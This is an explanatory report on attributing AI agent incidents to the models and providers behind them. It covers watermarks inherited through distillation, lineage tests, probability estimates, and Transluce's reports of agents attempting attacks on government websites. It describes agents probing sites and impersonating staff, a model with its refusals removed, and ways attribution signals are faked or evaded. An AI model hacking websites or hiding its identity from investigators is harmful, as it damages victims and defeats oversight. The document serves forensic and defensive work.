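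### When a distilled model inherits a watermark

Secret questions and their answers seldom pass to a student model, because they enter its training data only if someone happens to ask the teacher those questions. A text watermark is more likely to pass on, because it is in every answer used to train the student. Tsai and colleagues mention earlier work on "radioactive" text, whose watermark remains detectable in models trained on it.

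In the green-list design, the student can learn the watermark only if the same pattern comes up repeatedly. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and each green list depends on one preceding token, there are 50,000 lists, and 10 million tokens of the teacher's text contain about 200 examples of each on average. If each list depends on two preceding tokens, there are 2.5 billion lists, and the student can learn only those that follow common pairs of tokens. Changing the key regularly, or mixing the teacher's answers with a lot of unmarked text, makes the watermark even harder to learn.

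A weakly inherited watermark takes much more text to detect. In the earlier example, a detector needed about 48 tokens of the teacher's text. If a student picked up half of the teacher's surplus of green tokens, the detector would need about 190 tokens of the student's text, and if it picked up a tenth, about 4,800. Later training can also erase the watermark. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that fine-tuning often destroys a base model's watermark.

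A model trained on another model's outputs can inherit its watermark, which makes a positive result from a watermark detector harder to interpret. If a model trained on Claude's outputs wrote a ransom note, Anthropic's detector might find Claude's watermark in it even though Claude had no part in the attack. Searching Anthropic's request records could help show which model wrote the note, since a note written by the other model would not be in them.

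### Separating a skill's source from a model's ancestry

Even if a lineage test shows that the file from the seized machine descends from Heron 3.2, the invented model from the dental clinics, the skill used in the intrusion may have come from the later training or from the harness. Somebody may also have removed the model's refusals. The Stemma test includes an "abliterated" Qwen3, altered to stop it refusing requests. The test correctly groups this model with Qwen3, but that result would not reveal the alteration.

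To find the source, investigators can change one part at a time, as the clinics did. They build an isolated copy of the victim's server and give each combination of model and harness 100 attempts at the same task. Because the harness also affects behaviour, they compare the two models within each harness. The seized harness comes with a vulnerability scanner and a set of written procedures. The plain one can only run commands. These are invented results:

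| Model | Harness | Refused | Tried | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 3.2 | Plain | 92 | 8 | 2 |
| final-v7 | Plain | 3 | 97 | 24 |
| Heron 3.2 | Seized | 90 | 10 | 6 |
| final-v7 | Seized | 2 | 98 | 59 |

In the plain harness, final-v7 succeeded 24 times and Heron 3.2 only twice, because Heron 3.2 refused nearly every time. When Heron 3.2 did try, it succeeded in 25 percent of cases, the same rate as final-v7. The extra training removed the refusals, but the model already seems to have had the skill to break in. The seized harness raised the success rate of both models to about 60 percent.

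Heron 3.2 made only eight attempts, which is weak evidence because its true success rate could be anywhere from 3 to 65 percent. The few requests it accepted may also have been the easiest. Investigators can avoid both problems by giving the two models many more practice puzzles that need the same technique but that neither model refuses. If Heron 3.2 solves 52 of 200 puzzles and final-v7 solves 50, the extra training added little or no skill. If final-v7 solves 120, the training probably supplied much of its skill, just as Cursor's extra training made Composer 2 a much better coder than the Kimi model it was built on.

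The next steps depend on where the skill came from. If Heron 3.2 already had it, anyone who removes that model's refusals gets a model that can do the same, so investigators should warn Heron's developer and the likely targets. If the training supplied it, they should look for the training data and other copies of final-v7. The harness matters in either case because it more than doubled the success rate and would probably help other models too.

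### The dispute over distilling Claude

Distillation is the hardest case because the model does not inherit its weights from the supposed source of its skill. Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot distilled millions of exchanges with Claude involves three claims: that accounts connected with Moonshot obtained the exchanges, that Moonshot trained a model on them, and that this training gave the model abilities it would otherwise have lacked.

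Anthropic's records can support the first claim, since they show which accounts sent the requests and what Claude answered, but they can't show what happened to the answers afterwards. A company accused of this could reply that the accounts belonged to someone else, or that it was only comparing Claude with its own model. Very large numbers of similar requests, designed to draw out one skill after another, would make the second reply less believable, but only the company's training records could show whether it trained on Claude's answers.

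Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude, but this is only suggestive evidence that it was distilled from Claude, and none of the lineage tests above would settle the dispute. Zhu and colleagues explicitly treat a student as independent of its teacher if the two started from different random weights. The Stemma test likewise groups a Mistral model with Mistral even though it was distilled from a DeepSeek-R1 model. A negative result would therefore not clear Moonshot, and frequent agreement between Kimi and Claude could come from similar training data.

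An inherited watermark would be better evidence, but K3 probably has none. Researchers were already using K3 by early September 2026, barely a month after Anthropic began watermarking, so most of the text K3 learned from must predate the watermarking.

Testing the third claim would require an experiment. Moonshot could train two copies of the same starting model, one on Claude's answers and one on the same number of answers from another source, and compare their abilities. Outsiders could try this on a smaller open model, but the result might not hold for a model of K3's size. Without such a comparison, even proof that Moonshot had trained K3 on Claude's answers wouldn't show how much of K3's ability came from them.

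## Combining the evidence and stating how sure it is

An investigation usually ends with several pieces of evidence, such as a classifier's answer, a source address and a name the agent typed. Someone then has to combine them into a statement that a provider, journalist or regulator can act on. A common mistake is to present a method's accuracy in its published test as the probability that the answer is right.

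### Why 90 percent accuracy can mean a 72 percent chance

In an invented case, a classifier knows 15 models, all equally likely to have driven the agent, and identifies them correctly 90 percent of the time. The investigator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the agent ran on a model outside the list. The classifier can't answer "none of these", so in that case it names one of the 15 anyway, spreading its guesses evenly. In 1,000 investigations like this one, the results would be:

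| True model | Cases | Classifier is right | Classifier is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 800 | 720 | 80 |
| Not on the list | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 720 | 280 |

The classifier's answer is therefore right 72 percent of the time. The published figure of 90 percent applies only when the true model is on the list. If the intrusion looks like the work of an unreleased model, the investigator might put the chance of an unlisted model at 50 percent, which would lower the classifier's accuracy to 45 percent.

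How widely people use each model also matters. If model A drives only 1 percent of agents like this one, with everything else unchanged, the classifier is right 32 percent of the time when it names A, compared with 94 percent if A drives 30 percent of them.

The 90 percent is also an average over the 15 models. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) criticises tests that report a single score, because the score doesn't show how accuracy changes as the candidates become more alike. If each model is tested equally often, the classifier might identify 12 of them perfectly and three sizes of one family only half the time, confusing them with each other. It would still average 90 percent, but when it named one of those three, it would be right only 50 percent of the time.

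A method that can decline to answer does better. Yan and colleagues tested CAPTA, their set of disguised preference questions, with 20 models on the list and five left off. At a lenient setting, which rejected about 1 percent of genuine matches, it recognised 79.7 percent of the missing models as unknown and correctly identified 98.6 percent of the listed ones. At a strict setting, which rejected about 10 percent, it recognised 94.5 percent of the missing models and correctly identified 89.8 percent of the listed ones. If one case in five involves an unlisted model, a name from the lenient setting is right about 95 percent of the time and a name from the strict setting about 98 percent. The strict setting suits a public accusation, but the lenient one may be better for a private enquiry because it misses fewer genuine matches.

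An answer of "unknown" can also be wrong. *FLIPS* (2026) describes a method for recognising individual instances of models, a finer task than recognising the models themselves. The method flagged 41.1 percent of the samples from unfamiliar instances as unknown, but only 22.9 percent of all the samples it flagged came from unfamiliar instances.

### Adding another piece of evidence

Suppose the investigator then finds a settings file on the intruder's server that names the same model as the classifier. Such a file turns up in 60 percent of cases where the named model ran and 3 percent of cases where it did not, so its likelihood ratio is 60/3 = 20. It would appear in 432 of the 720 cases where the classifier is right and about eight of the 280 where it is wrong. The named model is therefore the right one in 432 of the roughly 440 cases with such a file, or 98 percent.

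The same calculation works with odds, which are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

(0.72 / 0.28) × 20 ≈ 51

Odds of 51 to 1 are a probability of 51/52, or about 98 percent.

The ratio of 20 has to hold against every alternative, including unlisted ones. Suppose the file gives only the address of the company's model service, and the one unlisted possibility is an unreleased model from the same company. The file is equally likely with either of the company's two models. It rules out most of the other listed models but not the unreleased one, so the probability of the named version rises only from 72 to 78 percent. If no other listed model comes from that company, the probability that the company supplied the model is over 99 percent.

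An honest conclusion would give separate probabilities for the company and the model version, because a single figure would either overstate confidence in the version or understate confidence in the company. For example, an investigator could write: "The model almost certainly came from this company (over 99 percent). It was probably version 3.2 (about 78 percent), and the main alternative is an unreleased model. We do not know who the operator was."

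### When two clues are really one

Multiplying by 20 is valid only if the new clue is independent of the classifier's mistakes. Instead of a settings file, an analyst might find a phrase in the agent's messages that model A uses in 40 percent of sessions and other models use in 2 percent. The ratio looks like 20 again, but if the classifier analysed the same messages, the phrase may be one of the reasons it chose A.

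The investigator therefore needs to know how often the phrase appears in sessions that the classifier correctly labels A and in sessions that it wrongly labels A. Suppose the rates are 42 percent and 14 percent. The ratio is then 3, and the probability that A wrote the session rises from 72 to 89 percent. If the phrase is equally common in both groups, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 72 percent.

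Clues can also share a source without anyone noticing. The agents that gave their model's name to Pasquini and colleagues' decoys probably got it from their harness's settings. If an operator put a false name there, it could appear both in an exposed settings file and in the agent's answer to a decoy, and an investigator might mistake the two for independent evidence.

Investigators' reports can overlap as well. Majid and colleagues, at the company Asymmetric Security, spent 48 hours investigating the activity of the agents reported to be OpenAI's. They used public data, including records from urlquery.net, which opens web links and publishes what it finds, and Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. The research lab Transluce had already used both. One request they examined was an attempted attack on a US Department of Education website that Transluce had already reported. Their work helps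 check whether Transluce read the records correctly, but it doesn't add a second set of records. The matches between Hugging Face's evidence and OpenAI's were much stronger because each company had collected its own.

### The signals compared

The percentages in this table come from tests with different candidates and conditions, so a higher figure doesn't necessarily mean a better method. "Not measured" means the evidence covered so far includes no error rate.

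| Signal | What it identifies | Who can read it | Best measured reliability | How cheaply someone can fake it | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source address | A cloud company, or a provider's own network | The target's owner | Not measured | Cloud addresses are cheap to rent; a provider's listed address is hard to fake | Relays, outdated lists |
| Connections, keys and settings files | The host, sometimes the model | Whoever has the machine or finds the files | Not measured | Cheaply, by using a stolen key or editing a file | Resellers, weights stored on the same machine |
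| Typed labels | A product or model ID | The target's owner or a customer | Not measured | Free | One changed setting |
| Signed web requests | The service | A website that saves the headers and the key | Not measured | Very hard without the private key | Leaving requests unsigned |
| The model's answer when asked its name | The developer, sometimes the model | Anyone who can talk to it | 64 of 102 models gave no false identity | Free | System prompts, distillation |
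| Clicks and timing | The model, in a known harness | A website with a tracking script | Macro F1 of 73–79% for 14 models, by Lugoloobi and colleagues | Random delays are cheap; imitating a chosen model is untested | A new harness, an unlisted model |
| Writing style | The company, less often the version | Anyone with enough text | 97.1% for five companies' models, by Sun and colleagues | Rewriting is cheap but often fails to hide the source | Close relatives, a new task or harness |
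| Name given to a decoy | The model | The decoy's owner | 84–90% for 15 models, by Pasquini and colleagues | One line in the system prompt | An agent told to lie, which cut accuracy to 8% |
| Preference questions | The model | Any website that asks them | 99.0% for 25 models, by Yan and colleagues | Cheaply, if the operator recognises the questions | Random answers, mismatched references |
| Harness habits at a decoy | The harness | The decoy's owner | 92% for four harnesses, by Pasquini and colleagues | Cheaply, by changing settings | Short sessions, updates |
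| One-word questions to a service | The version | Anyone with access | 92.5% for 94 models, by Parikh | A seller can pass known questions to the genuine model | System prompts, silent updates |
| Test jobs for a coding agent | The model, in a known harness | Anyone who can run the agent | 91–99% for 24 models, by Wang, Xie and colleagues | Untested | An unknown harness |
| Text watermark | The provider | The provider and approved users of its detector | 56–59% of 400-token texts caught, with 1% false alarms | Cheaply, by pasting in marked text | Paraphrase, translation, short texts |
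| Provider's records | The version, account and time | The provider, or police with a court order | Not measured | Hard for outsiders, but the provider controls the search | Deletion, private hardware |
| Comparison of weights | An ancestor of the model | Whoever has the file | All 69 related pairs found, by Zhu and colleagues | Untested | Distillation; shuffled units defeat the simpler test |
| Repeated mistakes | An ancestor of the model | Anyone who can query the suspect and has the parent's answer scores | 87.8% of related pairs found, with at most 1% false matches | Untested | Retraining on that type of question |
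| Planted secret questions | The developer of an ancestor | That developer | 100% after ordinary alterations | Easily, unless the developer registered the answers first | Deliberate removal |

A signal that is easy to fake can still be strong evidence if nobody had a reason to fake it, as with the word "kimi" in Cursor's requests. But motives can change, as they did when fake posts appeared after the report on the German wiki.

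### How Transluce graded its findings

Transluce's two September 2026 reports are good examples of graded attribution because they treat similar incidents differently according to the evidence. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) analyses tens of thousands of requests and labels parts of the evidence "higher confidence" or "moderate confidence". It reports three failed hacking attempts, against Data USA, a University of New Mexico library and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

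They linked two of the attempts, those on Data USA and the Australian institute, to the agents on the German wiki, which OpenAI had confirmed were its own, based on shared targets, tactics and timing. Shared targets alone would be weak evidence, since many people look up Australian health statistics. The timing is stronger evidence, because thousands of requests using one technique appeared from mid-April, and their number fell sharply on the same day as activity on the wiki. The two sites had no obvious connection, so something probably stopped the agents at their source.

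The link to the Australian institute received some support on the day Transluce published, when Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had got into several government websites and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues think these intrusions probably overlap with the incident they found. They did not directly link the New Mexico attempt to the wiki agents, and they were also less sure that the same agents made some simpler requests in November 2025.

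On 17 June 2026, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a Department of Education website through Arquivo.pt, and more than 10,000 of those requests contained a tag beginning with "oai". *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) compares the requests with a question from DeepSearchQA, a public Google benchmark that tests how well AI systems find facts online. The question asks which of four states had the most school counsellors per student reported as a victim of race-related harassment or bullying in 2017–2018. Of the tagged requests, 99.6 percent used the website's codes for that year, that subject and those states.

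The benchmark match is strong evidence of what the agents were doing, but anyone can download DeepSearchQA, so it doesn't show whose agents they were. The "OAI" tag points to OpenAI, and some agents on the German wiki had also used "OAI" in their names. The letters are also a standard prefix for library records, from the Open Archives Initiative, but that meaning has no obvious connection to a query about school bullying.

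A hoax is also unlikely. In the example that Transluce published, the first ten digits after "oai" give the time as many computers count it, in seconds since 1970. That time is 08:03:28 on 17 June, 17 seconds before the archive recorded the request. A program therefore seems to have generated the tag as it sent the request, months before the report on the wiki gave anyone a reason to imitate OpenAI's agents.

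The published address of the attempted attack, however, has no such tag, so the attack's link to OpenAI depends on the traffic around it, which involved the same website, archive and day. According to the Associated Press, Transluce said only that the agents appeared to originate from OpenAI.

On 28 May and 9 June, Arquivo.pt recorded 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada about divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of them tried to find or exploit weaknesses in the site. The agents used the same web archive as OpenAI's agents at about the same time, and they also pursued obscure data aggressively. But Transluce reported no tag and no matching benchmark question, and wrote that it did "not confidently attribute" the attempts to OpenAI.

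That caution was right. BetaKit's *"No indication" AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt* (2026) reports that, according to Canada's security agency, public government websites routinely receive such requests. Google, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cyberattacks by agents running on their models, so OpenAI was not the only candidate. An investigator who starts with even odds that the agents were OpenAI's, and judges the shared tactics three times as likely if they were, should be 75 percent sure. That is enough to justify asking OpenAI about the agents, but accusations made at that level of confidence would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

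Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists later cases from its volunteers. One, dated 14 October, describes a possible new task in which agents searched historical newspapers in five archives through urlquery.net. Its summary reads "Model and operator unknown", although the agents used the same service as those in the September report. *Incident Investigations* also lists a case from the same day in which models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families tried to get past a US government website's checks during benchmark runs. Such behaviour becomes weaker evidence against any one company as investigators find it in more companies' models.

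Confidence in the operator's identity needs a separate grade. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff during a third-party evaluation involving a company called Trajectory Labs. "An agent running on company X's model" is therefore safer than "company X's agent" until someone has identified the operator.

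### What happens to the caveats

Confidence grades are easily lost when others repeat a finding. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Kahn and Nolan, 2026) attributes the New Mexico attempt to OpenAI's agents, although Transluce had not directly linked the two. It also attributes the other two attempts to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Transluce had linked those attempts to the wiki agents, and the researchers who discovered the wiki agents believe they were a different group from the Hugging Face attackers.

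The Canadian case shows that even an explicit caveat may not keep the company from being named in a headline. Transluce's title mentioned only "AI agents", and Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website* (2026) did the same and quoted the caveat. But the Russian site SecurityLab (2026) ran a headline stating that an OpenAI agent had tried to break into the Canadian public sector.

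Tentatively naming a company in public can therefore do much of the damage of accusing it. It can also do some good, as when OpenAI began reviewing the findings and gave Canadian officials an initial briefing. Investigators who name a company tentatively should state their doubt in the same sentence as the name, ideally in the title, because many readers will see nothing else.

### How sure to be before acting

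The required confidence depends on the cost of each mistake. If *C* is the harm done by acting on a wrong answer and *B* is the benefit of acting on a right one, acting is worthwhile when the probability *p* of being right satisfies

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

**Quietly alerting a provider.** A wrong alert might take up a day of the company's time as it searches its records, while a correct one might prevent damage equivalent to losing 20 days. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 5 percent. An investigator should alert several companies at once if each is a plausible source. The alert should give the estimated probability and the alternatives, so that the company doesn't treat a guess as a finding. A vague tip sent to fifty companies would be less useful, because their staff would soon stop reading such messages.

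Victims should hear even sooner, because they can check their systems without knowing which model was involved. Transluce told the Department of Education on 25 September and the Canadian government on 28 September, before it published its full report on 30 September. It also gave OpenAI data on agents' visits to US government websites.

Publicly naming the wrong provider can drive away its customers and expose the accuser to a lawsuit. It can also leave the responsible agent running, because investigators stop looking and the real provider has no reason to check its own agents. Publishing a correct name does less good if the provider and the victims already know, though it can still warn others and pressure a company that does nothing. If a false accusation would do 19 times as much harm as a correct one would do good, naming the provider is justified only when the probability that it is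 responsible is above 19/20, or 95 percent.

By that standard, the classifier's 72 percent in the invented case is far too low, while 98 percent is enough if the two pieces of evidence are independent. At least one piece should also be hard to fake. The threshold applies to whatever the investigator names, so evidence strong enough to name the company may not be strong enough to name the version.

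The best argument for a lower threshold is that silence also harms people. Australia's government said OpenAI did not tell it about a June attack until 10 September. Transluce found similar activity as late as 16 September. By the start of October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), which quotes Reuters. Any of them could have checked its systems earlier if it had known what to look for.

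Most of that harm comes from withholding the warning, which investigators can publish without naming the provider. Transluce's volunteers, for example, published the newspaper searches without naming any company. If the warning describes the requests, with dates and addresses, other website owners can search their logs for them. Investigators can also give the provider a deadline for answering. If the agents are still active, a few days is more sensible than the 90 days security researchers often allow to fix a software flaw. A provider's silence after the deadline is a reason to publish the evidence, but it doesn't make the identification more certain.

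A regulator ordering a model's withdrawal has to be right about both the version and the source of the fault. If there is a 98 percent chance that Heron 3.2 drove the agent and a 60 percent chance that the fault is in the model rather than the harness or the prompt, the chance that withdrawal would fix the problem is 0.98 × 0.60, or about 59 percent.

In the dental clinics' case, withdrawing Heron 3.2 would cost its users 400 days of work and keeping a flawed version would cost 1,440 days a year, so a developer with no better evidence on the way needed to be only 28 percent sure. A regulator can often demand the provider's records or have someone rerun the model, and waiting for the result costs only the losses in the meantime. If *L* is the loss during the wait when the version really is flawed, and the result will settle the question, ordering the withdrawal now is better when

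*p* > 400 / (400 + *L*)

| Time until better evidence arrives | Loss while waiting, if the version is flawed | Probability needed to withdraw now |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 28 days of work | 94% |
| One month | 120 days of work | 77% |

At 59 percent, the regulator should wait in both cases and use the time to get the evidence. If each loss were ten times as large, the threshold for a one-week wait would fall to about 59 percent, so the decision would be close. For an agent that could shut down a hospital or a power grid, the regulator should order a temporary suspension on much weaker evidence and lift it if the records point to another model.
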